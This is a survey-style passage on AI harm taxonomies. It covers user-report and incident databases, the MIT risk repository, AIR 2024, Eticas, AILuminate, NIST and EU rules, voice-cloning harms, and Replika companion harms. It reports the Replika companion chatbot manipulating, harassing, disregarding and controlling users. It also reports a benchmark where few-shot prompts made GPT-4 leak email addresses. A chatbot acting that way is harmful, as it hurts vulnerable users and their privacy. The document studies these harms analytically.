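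The grief users posted about when the company took their chatbot away is the best argument for building taxonomies from user reports. Experts could have put that grief under a broad heading such as overreliance, but a developer reading that heading would probably have thought about people using a chatbot too much, not about what happens when they lose it. The posts also appeared within days of the change, while revising an expert taxonomy can take months or years.

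### Who reports, and what goes unreported

Press attention influences which incidents enter a database, and Li and colleagues expect that attention to favour sensational or familiar events such as deepfakes. Companies have little incentive to publish the faults they find in testing, and people who use AI at work or school without permission tend to hide it.

Coverage also varies with an outlet's political leaning and country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied English-language articles from six countries. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental risks. Indian and Israeli outlets gave socioeconomic and environmental risks less attention than outlets in the United States, Britain, Australia and South Africa did. A database that drew mainly on one country's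 press would reflect that press's emphasis.

Across the whole sample, however, Allaham and colleagues found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category. Rao and colleagues had found them in only 4% of incidents and suggested that the news is less likely to report slow, systemic harms. Together, the two results suggest instead that the press does cover these subjects, but that a database of single events leaves out trends such as illustrators' falling incomes. Recruiting more volunteers to read the news would therefore not solve the problem.

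Reddit has different biases. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the model processed only posts of at least 50 words. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums by how much each forum's users discussed AI harms in May and June 2026. This could exclude forums that had many complaints in early 2025 but few by then, which may exaggerate the growth of some complaints over time.

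User complaints and incident reports also describe harm to different people. More than 70% of the Reddit posts describe harm to the person posting, whereas most of Li and colleagues' incidents hurt people who had not used the system. Fraud and deepfakes each account for less than 3% of the posts, but malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents. People may not know that a deepfake of them exists, whereas subscribers notice at once when a favourite chatbot changes. These percentages don't measure how likely each harm is, because nobody counts how often people use AI without anything going wrong.

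### What the public notices and misses

People can report only the problems they recognise. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. Some participants read only about a use, such as asking for a nut-free recipe, and had to say what might go wrong. Others also read about the failure, such as Waso giving a recipe that contained nuts, with no warning.

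When asked what might go wrong, participants mentioned poor output in 27.8% of their answers and hallucination in 26.7%. They rarely thought of malicious use or of how developers collect data, the two most common failure modes in the 499 incidents. They could see that a chatbot's answer was wrong, but they could not tell from it whose work the developer had used to train the model. When they read descriptions of failures, however, they tended to rate failures in the use of AI as more likely than other kinds.

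The harms participants named depended more on the situation than on the failure mode. The recipe and a quiz question about African countries both illustrated a failure of common sense, but participants associated the recipe with bodily injury and the quiz question with wasted time and false beliefs. People would therefore learn less from a public warning that AI "lacks common sense" than from one about recipes and allergies.

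When survey participants explained their general opinion of AI's impact, 11.6% mentioned the environment. But Li and colleagues found only three incidents involving resource demands, and the Reddit taxonomy has no environmental category. People may worry about a harm without having an incident to report or a complaint to post.

Before the survey, eight experts checked the scenarios, with four experts reviewing each scenario. After reading a written explanation, at least three of the four accepted the intended failure mode in 21 of the 24 scenarios. This is some evidence that people can apply the failure modes consistently, but agreeing with an explanation is easier than classifying a case unaided. In four scenarios, at least three experts had also chosen a different failure mode before they read the explanation. One expert could not say when a use of a general-purpose chatbot would count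 as "unanticipated".

The survey's participants were unusually familiar with generative AI, since 93% already used it. Most scenarios also asked them to imagine themselves as the user, which may have made them less likely to think of users as wrongdoers. People who did not use generative AI mentioned data collection more often, and some may have avoided the technology because of it. Li and colleagues recommend a nationally representative survey, which might find more awareness of data collection as a problem.

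## Merged lists, and what happens when they become tests and rules

By the end of 2025, researchers, companies and governments had published dozens of taxonomies of AI risk, and most covered only part of the subject. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 74 frameworks, extracted 1,725 risks from them, and sorted the risks into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, the narrowest only one and the widest 20. Different frameworks also used the same word for different problems. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government spying on people.

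### How the MIT repository grew out of an earlier taxonomy

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the repository as a public database. In April 2024 they searched for English-language documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks, leaving out lists limited to one sector or one kind of risk. The searches produced 17,288 records, and the researchers screened 7,945 of them with software that chose which records to show next based on their earlier decisions. After following citations and consulting experts, they had 43 documents, and they later added 31 more from recommendations.

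They started from the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and tried to place the extracted risks in it. They then looked for themes among the risks that did not fit, changed the categories and tried again until every relevant risk fit. The risks that most often did not fit the taxonomy were failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and the effects of competition and weak governance.

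| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaking or inferring sensitive information; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
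| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competition between developers; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI systems interacting |

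This method is quicker than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy shapes how risks are interpreted. The first six domains largely follow Weidinger and colleagues' six areas. The seventh holds much of what was left over, so it includes both systems that fail under unusual conditions and the question of whether AI systems have rights.

A second taxonomy sorts the same risks by cause. It began as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways an AI system could become dangerous. It records who or what caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk occurs before or after release. Fraud using a faked recording of an executive would be classified as human-caused, intentional and after release. The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people. They placed 62% after release and 13% before it.

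The timing category can mislead a developer looking for a remedy. The almond sauce from the first section would count as a risk after release because the customer ate it then, even though the fault may have been in testing. Slattery and colleagues also concede that splitting causes between humans and AI simplifies cases in which both contribute.

The percentages are based on entries in documents, not incidents. The 74 documents are also not independent, since they include several related taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues. AI welfare appears in only two documents, but the repository has no estimates of likelihood or severity that could show whether it deserves more attention. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

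### AIR 2024, a list made from rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) takes its categories from policy documents instead of research. It covers eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers went through every line by hand because language models might have invented categories. They found 314 types of risk and grouped them into 45 categories, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

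The number 314 makes the list look more varied than it is. For privacy, the compilers combined each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, which produced 72 entries. They produced another 60 by combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics. Together, these combinations make up 42% of the list. They can still help a tester, who might otherwise check for discrimination by race and forget caste.

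The categories differ from academic ones because most of the company documents set out what customers may not do. Harassment alone has 11 entries, including threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Companies have less reason to list harms they cause themselves, such as poor pay for data workers, in these documents. The compilers also excluded documents that discussed general problems such as hallucination without naming specific risks of use.

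No company policy mentioned disempowering workers. That category came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which warned against undermining workers' rights and worsening their jobs. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, had entries on disrupting social order that matched Chinese regulations, and the compilers say enforcing some of these amounts to censorship.

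A law can mention a risk without creating a duty. European laws open with recitals, which explain the law's aims but are not binding. The compilers found 23 of their 45 categories in the EU's AI Act and data protection law when they included recitals, but only seven were attached to mandatory requirements in the AI Act. That count dates from 2024, before the EU amended the Act.

### Causes and outcomes on the same list

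Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, objects that such catalogues mix different kinds of things. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites lists that put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. An auditor of a hiring tool could measure discriminatory outcomes in its recommendations. Dataset bias would help explain those outcomes, and making the team more diverse might be part of the remedy. An auditor who treated all three as separate risks could count one problem three times.

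The complaint applies to the MIT repository, where environmental harm is an outcome and governance failure is a possible cause of many outcomes. Eticas's own taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Each subcategory is meant to describe a risk, and a separate list gives the "mechanisms" through which that risk appears. The company splits a subcategory if assessing it would take two methods, and merges two subcategories if auditors would always test them together.

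Eticas's objection partly applies to its own categories. Its "Governance" category includes missing documentation, which harms people only if something else goes wrong. Eticas also treats unequal service and unequal allocation of opportunities as mechanisms of discrimination, while Shelby and colleagues treat them as types of harm. An auditor can reasonably distinguish mechanisms from harms differently than a researcher studying people's experience does, but their counts of "risks" will then not be comparable.

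### What a test of leaked data has to specify

Galdon Clavell and colleagues follow one risk, the leaking of personal data, from its entry in the taxonomy to a grade. "The model may leak personal data" is too vague to measure. A tester first has to settle:

- how the data reached the model, since it may come from training text or from something a user entered earlier;
- which data to look for, such as email addresses, because an average over many types can hide the one that leaks most;
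- how hard to press the model for it;
- what to count, in this case the share of trials in which the data appears in the answer;
- what share is serious, and how to combine several results into one grade.

They used published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, from the public benchmark DecodingTrust. The benchmark places email addresses in the model's input and checks whether the model reveals them. When the prompt included no examples of a model disclosing such data, GPT-4-0314 revealed the addresses in 0% of trials. With one example the rate was 51%, and with three it was 84%.

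Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, then bases the grade on the highest severity. The result is an E, the worst grade. A tester who had tried only the first version would have reported a trivial concern. Reporting only the average rate, 45%, would have obscured how easily the model's protection failed.

The severity thresholds depend on where the leaked data came from. A leak of data that a user entered reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60%, but a leak from training text reaches it at 30%. A rate of 51% would therefore be a 4 for user-entered data and a 5 for training text. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by saying that people who enter data have some awareness of the exposure, while people whose details were in the training text have none. Someone who disagreed with that judgement could give the same measurements a different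 grade.

The grade provides little information about current models, and Eticas describes the thresholds as a first attempt. The company publishes its full method only for worked examples and keeps most of its other tests and thresholds private, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The test also does not show whether anyone misused a leaked address.

### MLCommons' twelve hazards

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, has made a similar conversion for general-purpose chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a benchmark with 12 categories of hazard, meaning a potential source of harm:

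- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which may be acceptable in some products.

The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. A group of language models then judges whether each answer breaks the rules. The score is the percentage of answers that do, and most grades depend on a comparison:

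relative score = chatbot's score / reference score

The benchmark takes the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. A chatbot earns "Very Good" if its relative score is 0.5 or less, and "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the reference score is 2% and a chatbot gives 96 unsafe answers, or 0.8%. Its relative score is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, so it earns "Very Good". If the reference score improves to 1%, the same chatbot drops to "Good" even though it hasn't changed. The benchmark also grades each hazard separately because unsafe answers can be concentrated in one subject. If all 96 concerned suicide, the chatbot's failure rate on that subject would be 9.6%.

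The rules for judging answers show how part of a harm can be left out when it is turned into a test. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the judges check whether the answer contains advice and a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. The chatbot that told a person with aneurysm symptoms that they were probably hungover could pass by adding that they should consult a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the things the benchmark does not test.

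Every test consists of one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark cannot detect the cumulative effects of repeated conversations. MLCommons gives the same reason for leaving out bias. A separate group has begun work on bias, limiting it to stereotypes about two genders. The group sends a model pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a girl who does ballet and one about a boy who does, and compares how positive the answers are. The narrow scope makes a test feasible but leaves most of the representational harms in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy for later.

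According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, and every model tested did worse when testers tried to trick it. Neither result shows whether users become dependent on those models. Ghosh and colleagues write that their list of hazards "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

### NIST's profile and its revision

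The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework in January 2023 and a companion "profile" for generative AI in July 2024. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, under the same executive order that had mentioned workers. Companies can choose whether to follow it.

The profile is broader than the MLCommons list. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary, names its 12 risks as:

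- information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias;
- human-AI configuration, which includes overreliance and emotional attachment;
- information integrity, which includes disinformation;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
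- obscene or degrading content;
- the value chain, meaning components from other suppliers.

The profile's future is uncertain. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to revise the main framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reports. These topics correspond to three of the profile's risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. In 2026, NIST wrote on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that the framework "is being revised", and the page still listed the profile. If the revision extends to the profile, those risks could be removed from it for political reasons, whether or not anyone can measure them.

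### Europe's code of practice and its ban on "nudification"

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they have more discretion to decide which of these apply.

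For individual AI systems, the Act sets broad requirements and relies on technical standards for the details. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full list of these standards was still unpublished after its deadline. Companies therefore know, for example, that a high-risk system must be accurate, but they do not yet have a complete official method for deciding whether it is accurate enough.

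The ban on "nudification" apps is far more specific. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) quotes the text, which forbids selling or using a system that generates realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

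Non-consensual sexual imagery was not prominent in the merged lists. In the MIT repository, humiliating or sexual imagery is one example in the fraud and manipulation subdomain, and only one company in AIR 2024 prohibited non-consensual nudity by name. The harm was still suited to a legal ban, because each case involves an identifiable victim, a particular image and a person who made it.

Even so, the ban covers only part of the harm. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. The names of others appeared on pages that combined their biographies with links to nudification tools, or in search results that remained after a site had closed.

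A ban on making an image does not remove it from the internet. Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, while new rules in the United States and Britain require it within 48 hours. They also want the ban to cover sites that direct people to the tools, and the misuse of models that anyone can download and run.

### Which harms get through

The table compares seven harms across the lists. The last column includes the AI Act, the code of practice and data protection law.

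| Harm | Slattery and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues | Autio and colleagues | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Included | Tested | Included | Named in the code |
| Personal data in an answer | Included | Tested | Included | Data protection law |
| Sexual images made without consent | An example under fraud and manipulation | Only text about sharing such images | Included | Banned |
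| Stereotypes | Included | Left out; pilot on gender | Included | Data requirements for high-risk systems, not yet in force |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Included | Left out | Included | Only where it involves harmful manipulation |
| Job losses from automation | Included | Left out | Not named | Not named |
| Environmental damage | Included | Left out as "untestable" | Included | Energy records for general-purpose models |

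Tests and rules based on harm categories mostly keep the harms that a tester can see in one answer or that a court can connect to one act. They more often leave out cumulative and societal harms. The NIST profile is the clearest exception, perhaps because it is voluntary and only suggests actions, so it can include a risk without setting a pass mark.

A harm can be visible in a single answer and still be hard to test. Judging false medical advice takes medical knowledge, whereas almost anyone can check for a disclaimer. Environmental damage can't be tested by sending prompts to a chatbot, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that auditors can assess it by adding up energy use and emissions over a system's life. They give it its own category, yet it is not among the five areas for which Eticas has defined its testing method. Overreliance, which Weidinger and colleagues called "anticipated"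 in 2021, is still only an "emerging" risk in Eticas's taxonomy.

Testers also disagree about what they can measure. Eticas considers copyright questions outside the scope of a system audit, while MLCommons's official test includes 1,000 prompts on intellectual property. Whether a group considers a harm untestable can therefore depend as much on its methods and budget as on the harm itself.

Some societal harms do appear in binding or official rules, particularly those that worry governments. The European code includes manipulation and loss of control, neither of which can be fully detected from a single answer. Chinese regulations require an ethical review of systems that can mobilise public opinion. That category covers both propaganda tools and tools for organising protests, though a citizen might consider the first dangerous and the second beneficial.

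## Synthetic speech: sorting harms by how a person is exposed

When a fraudster copies a young man's voice and phones his grandmother for money, the grandson loses control of his voice and the grandmother may lose her savings. Under most of the lists in the previous section, the call would count as fraud, which covers only the harm to the grandmother. The taxonomy in *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) covers both harms.

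The taxonomy covers speech generators. A text-to-speech program reads written text aloud in a stock voice. A voice cloning program also takes a sample of somebody's speech and reads the text in that person's voice. A voice conversion program changes a recording so that someone else seems to be speaking.

Weidinger and colleagues listed impersonation under fraud. Hutiri and colleagues object that impersonators often have other aims, such as harassing someone or influencing an election. They also found that existing taxonomies named the harm without recording who suffered it or who was responsible.

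### Thirty-five incidents

The researchers searched the AIID, AIAAIC, the OECD's monitor and an internal database, and found 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023. They first labelled each incident with harms from existing taxonomies and with the people involved, but struggled to fit the results into a single scheme. So they borrowed the term "pathway to harm" from environmental risk assessment, where it means the chain of events that must happen before a harm occurs. They then revised the framework and relabelled the incidents several times.

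The sample is small, and the paper gives no figure for annotator agreement. Some entries coded as harms are only risks. One is Amazon's plan to let Alexa speak in a dead relative's voice. In two others, journalists cloned their own voices to get past voice checks at banks and a government service. The coders recorded a financial loss for both, although nobody lost money.

### Exposure and intent

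The framework's first dimension is how the affected person is exposed to the system. An incident can involve several people who are exposed in different ways, and the same person can be exposed in more than one way.

| Exposure | Who is in this position | Types of harm | Incidents (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of | Someone whose voice or identity the system imitates | Compelled to speak; own voice taken | 32 |
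| Interacts with | Someone who hears the generated voice or talks to it | Impacted; deceived | 19 |
| Suffers due to | Anyone who bears the consequences, whether or not they heard the voice | Economic, cultural, physical and social harms; harm to reputation or mind | 33 |
| Excluded from | People whom the system leaves out or represents badly | Stereotyping; erasure; homogenisation | 0 |

The second dimension is the responsible party's intent. Creators put resources into training a system, while deployers use an existing one with little or no further training. Either may intend harm or cause it while pursuing another aim.

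In 15 of the incidents, someone deployed a generator to cause harm, for purposes such as fraud, trolling or swaying an election. In 13, harm resulted from creating a system or a clone, usually for profit or entertainment. In the other seven, harm resulted from deploying a generator with no harmful aim, such as to narrate a video. No incident involved a generator created to cause harm.

That category is empty partly because of how the terms are defined. A fraudster who uploads a stolen recording to a commercial cloning service counts as a deployer, and has no reason to train a new system when the service is cheap and makes few checks. The empty category therefore doesn't show that the companies selling these services are blameless. Hutiri and colleagues say that firms selling voice cloning without adequate safeguards make consumer fraud easier, but their table of incidents records only the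 fraudster's intent.

Intent can also be hard to judge from a news report. New York's mayor used generated speech in languages he does not speak to invite residents to local events, and some people felt misled. The coders classed this as deployment to harm, with electoral sway as the motive. They gave the same code to a fake recording in which a Slovak party leader seemed to discuss rigging an election, released two days before the vote.

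### The specific harms

The taxonomy lists 31 specific harms, eight of which affect people who are the subject of generated speech. One of the eight is violation of the right to self-determination, when somebody takes away a person's control over their own identity. Hutiri and colleagues also apply this to the dead, as in an incident where videos on social media made murdered children appear to narrate their own deaths.

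They separate several ways of taking a voice that everyday language might call identity theft:

- Impersonation is pretending to be a specific person, for entertainment or fraud.
- Identity theft is copying someone's likeness to gain from a crime.
- Identity hijack is taking a voice for its qualities, without caring whose it is.
- A violation of the right to publicity is exploiting a recognisable name or voice commercially.

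Voice actors mostly suffer identity hijack. Greg Marston signed a contract in 2005 without knowing that it allowed unlimited AI use of his recordings. He later found a clone of his voice for sale on other companies' websites. The buyers did not want Marston in particular, so a law against impersonation might not help him. The remaining harms to subjects are copyright theft, data laundering (collecting recordings without real consent) and coercion into accepting bad terms.

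The taxonomy describes people who interact with a generated voice only as affected or deceived by it. Most of the detail is in the 23 harms that result. For example, loss of income is separate from loss of livelihood, in which a person can no longer practise a profession and may lose an identity and a community with it. Emotional harm is an injury to someone's feelings, psychological distress is more severe and lasting, and "mental disintegration" includes no longer being sure whether one is talking to a living or a dead relative.

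Some of the 31 are actions rather than outcomes. Coercion and collusion between companies are things the responsible party does, and the resulting harm is a voice actor's lost income. Deception appears twice, as a kind of interaction and as a harm to the mind. In the voice actors' cases it refers to misleading contracts, which would have been just as misleading if no speech had been generated.

### From a Telegram account to a locked-down school

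In February 2023, a caller who sounded like a panicked man told police in Dubuque, Iowa, that he had placed explosives in Hempstead High School. The school went into lockdown, and officers searched it but found nothing. This was "swatting", reporting a false emergency so that armed police rush to somebody's home, school or workplace. Vice traced the call to Torswats, an account on the messaging app Telegram that charged $75 to close a school and $50 to have police handcuff a victim and search the house. Torswats used a synthetic voice in 33 of the 35 recordings it had posted, and could change what the voice said quickly enough to answer an operator's questions.

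The path begins with the unidentified maker of the voice software. Vice could not establish whether the software used AI, although the AI Incident Database describes the voices as AI-generated. Torswats was the deployer, and a 16-year-old accused of ordering the threats was its customer. The police interacted with the voice and were deceived, then became responsible parties too because they might break down a door. The pupils and residents never heard the voice but suffered the consequences, as did anyone who needed the police for a real emergency. Nobody was the subject, since the voice imitated no particular person.

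The same database also classifies the incident under the MIT taxonomy, placing it in one subdomain, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and labelling it as caused by a human, intentional and occurring after release. These labels are enough for counting incidents, but the exposure scheme also shows where someone could have intervened to stop the harm. For example, a software company might have refused the customer, or an emergency operator might have recognised the voice from earlier calls.

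The scheme is weaker on motive. Hutiri and colleagues coded the motive as "lawlessness", which describes the act, not the reason for it. In February 2025 a court sentenced Alan Filion, an 18-year-old Californian, to 48 months in prison after he admitted making more than 375 swatting and threat calls. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*, he did it "for both profit and recreation". The announcement mentions neither Torswats nor a synthetic voice, but it describes a similar paid service in the same period. The taxonomy lists profit and entertainment only as motives of people who did not intend harm.

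### Comparison with Shelby and colleagues

Hutiri and colleagues compared their list of harms with that of Shelby and colleagues. Many harms on the second list had not appeared in the 35 incidents, including environmental damage, discrimination in banking and insurance, weakened social bonds, and the extra work people do when a product serves them badly. Stereotyping and erasure were also absent. To cover such harms, Hutiri and colleagues added two types, "participation harms" and "misrepresentation", to an extended version of their taxonomy.

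They write that Shelby's taxonomy was not designed for generative systems and so lacks harms to people who are the subject of AI or interact with it. Their table shows a smaller gap. It lists equivalents in Shelby's taxonomy for three of the eight harms to subjects, such as non-consensual data collection for data laundering, and for one interaction harm, behavioural manipulation. The five harms to subjects with no equivalent are impersonation, identity hijack, copyright theft, coercion and violation of the right to publicity. Shelby's taxonomy is therefore weakest on harms that involve copying a recognisable person.

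Speech generators may exclude people even though the incidents include no such cases, since a missing accent seldom makes the news. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) asked 250 people to rate stock voices in their own accents from two popular services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They found that quality differed between five accents of English. The choice of voices was also uneven. ElevenLabs offered only Nigerian voices under "African", so a Kenyan customer would have experienced what the taxonomy calls homogenisation. Hutiri and colleagues expect similar problems for people with speech impediments, who could benefit greatly from the technology if developers design it with them in mind.

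### Newer cases of voice cloning

In 2025 Sharon Brightwell, a retired woman in Florida, answered a call from someone who was crying and sounded like her daughter April. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man posing as April's lawyer then asked for $15,000 in bail, and Brightwell gave the cash to a courier (SmarterArticles, *The Three-Second Theft*, 2026).

This case fits the scheme easily. April is the subject, and the fraudsters took her voice. Her mother interacted with the clone, was deceived, lost money and presumably suffered distress. The fraudsters deployed a generator to cause harm. Apart from the amount and the names, the coding matches that of the Canadian grandparents in the 2023 incidents. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a fake kidnapping that also has a close precedent among the 35.

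Sorting harms by exposure makes defences easier to compare. A family safe word, which a voice expert recommends in Arshad's article, protects the person who answers the telephone, but a stranger still has a copy of the daughter's voice. AntiFake, a tool that Hutiri and colleagues mention, protects the subject by altering recordings before she publishes them so that cloning software can't copy her voice properly, but it doesn't protect recordings that are already online.

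A dispute in Scotland is harder to classify. The voice actor Gayanne Potter alleges that the train company ScotRail used a synthetic version of her voice for announcements without her proper consent. If she is right, this is identity hijack. But the coding used for the 35 incidents has only one column for intent, and whoever trained the voice (a creator) may have had different knowledge and motives from ScotRail (a deployer). Passengers also interact with the voice, but it is hard to say that a correct announcement harms them.

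### Live voice assistants

Most of the 35 incidents involve a recording or telephone call made to influence a listener. A voice assistant, by contrast, holds a conversation the user chose to start. If it wrongly tells a user with chest pain that there is nothing to worry about, the only labels for the interaction are "impacted by" and "deceived by", and neither identifies the problem. The extended version does better because it adds five kinds of interaction from Weidinger and colleagues, including receiving false or dangerous information and becoming reliant on the system. The reliance label would also have to cover emotional dependence.

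The intent dimension is less useful here. Hutiri and colleagues do not treat an AI system as a responsible party, so they would attribute the bad advice to the company, probably as an unintended harm from adding a feature. This keeps humans accountable, but they would classify the harm the same way whether the company had tested the assistant for years or not at all.

A voice assistant may also misrecognise a user's accent. The extended taxonomy places the resulting extra labour under "suffers due to", although it arises while the user is interacting with the assistant and could equally be classed as exclusion. If the company trains a new voice on the user's recordings without permission, the user also becomes a subject. Because one person can be exposed in several ways, it is better to consider all four exposures for each person than to assign each person to only one.

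### Reuse for images and video

Hutiri and colleagues proposed extending the scheme to pictures. A victim of fake pornography would be the subject of a "devious depiction", the visual counterpart of being compelled to speak, and would have her "face and body image taken", the counterpart of losing her voice.

Li and colleagues later drew on this framework for the questions they asked about their incidents, including those with images and video, but they did not use its four exposures. By "user" they mean the person operating the system, so the defrauded grandmother is a bystander in their scheme, whereas in the four-exposure scheme she interacts with the voice. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, separately identifies children who appear in synthetic media without ever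 having used the system, which is close to the "subject of" exposure.

*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) separates harms that begin when someone generates a likeness from those that begin only when someone distributes it, a difference the exposure scheme does not record. A misleading picture of a politician may hurt nobody until someone shares it, so a social media platform can still prevent the harm. Some sexual images do harm as soon as they exist, so only those who build or run the generator can prevent it.

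Even for speech, the scheme has not become standard. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) builds a new taxonomy from 569 incidents, 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people, about half of them voice actors. Some reports describe fears rather than events. The taxonomy has 82 risks in six categories and compares groups such as celebrities, voice actors and the general public. It includes the "liar's dividend", in which someone dismisses a genuine recording as a fake. Speech generators can therefore harm the person who made the recording even when nobody has generated any speech.

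Images may also provide examples for the category that had none for speech. A company that trained a model for a "nudification" app, for example, would have created it to harm. If the company instead built the app on somebody else's model, it would still count as a deployer, although the person in the picture would be harmed no less.

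## Companion chatbots and game characters

People use companion chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Some users talk to one every day for years, whereas in most of the voice-cloning incidents a single recording or telephone call did the damage. These users come to expect things of the chatbot, so a cold reply can hurt even if it is accurate and polite. The chatbot may also store what they tell it, which can make it more comforting but also better at pressuring them. Many companions also play fictional roles, as game characters do, and hostile words may be part of the role.

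Weidinger and colleagues anticipated in 2021 that people would rely too much on human-like systems, but they had little evidence from companion chatbots. Researchers now have surveys, a few experiments and large collections of conversations.

### Thirteen harmful behaviours in one companion app

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied Replika, an app launched in 2017 in which each user shapes a digital companion. They downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the Reddit forum for Replika users. Many posts included screenshots of conversations, and the researchers used software to extract the text. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, and they paired each excerpt with its original post.

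The researchers first wrote a codebook, a list of categories with definitions, based on existing harm taxonomies. Most of the categories were bad outcomes, such as emotional harm, loss of agency and financial loss. Two researchers separately tested the codebook on 400 excerpts, and it worked poorly. A screenshot shows what Replika wrote but often not what happened to the user afterwards, so a coder looking for an outcome may have to guess. The codebook also left out manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity.

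In one excerpt, a user told Replika that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika answered that it was Monday and time to go back to work. Coming from a companion, the reply was a snub, and the user was furious. An equally irrelevant search result would only have been useless.

Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the codebook around the chatbot's behaviour. They borrowed categories from research on human relationships, including disregard, dominance, manipulation and infidelity. The new version had 12 categories, and another round of coding added a thirteenth. When the two researchers tested it on 400 new excerpts, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between coders, was above 0.67 for every category.

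| Category | Excerpts | Behaviours in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 (34.3%) | Sexual misconduct (1,678); antisocial acts, such as a simulated bank robbery (1,036); physical aggression (825) |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 (25.9%) | Disregard (1,358); control (639); manipulation (365); infidelity (314) |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 (18.7%) | Factual errors and false claims about the chatbot itself |
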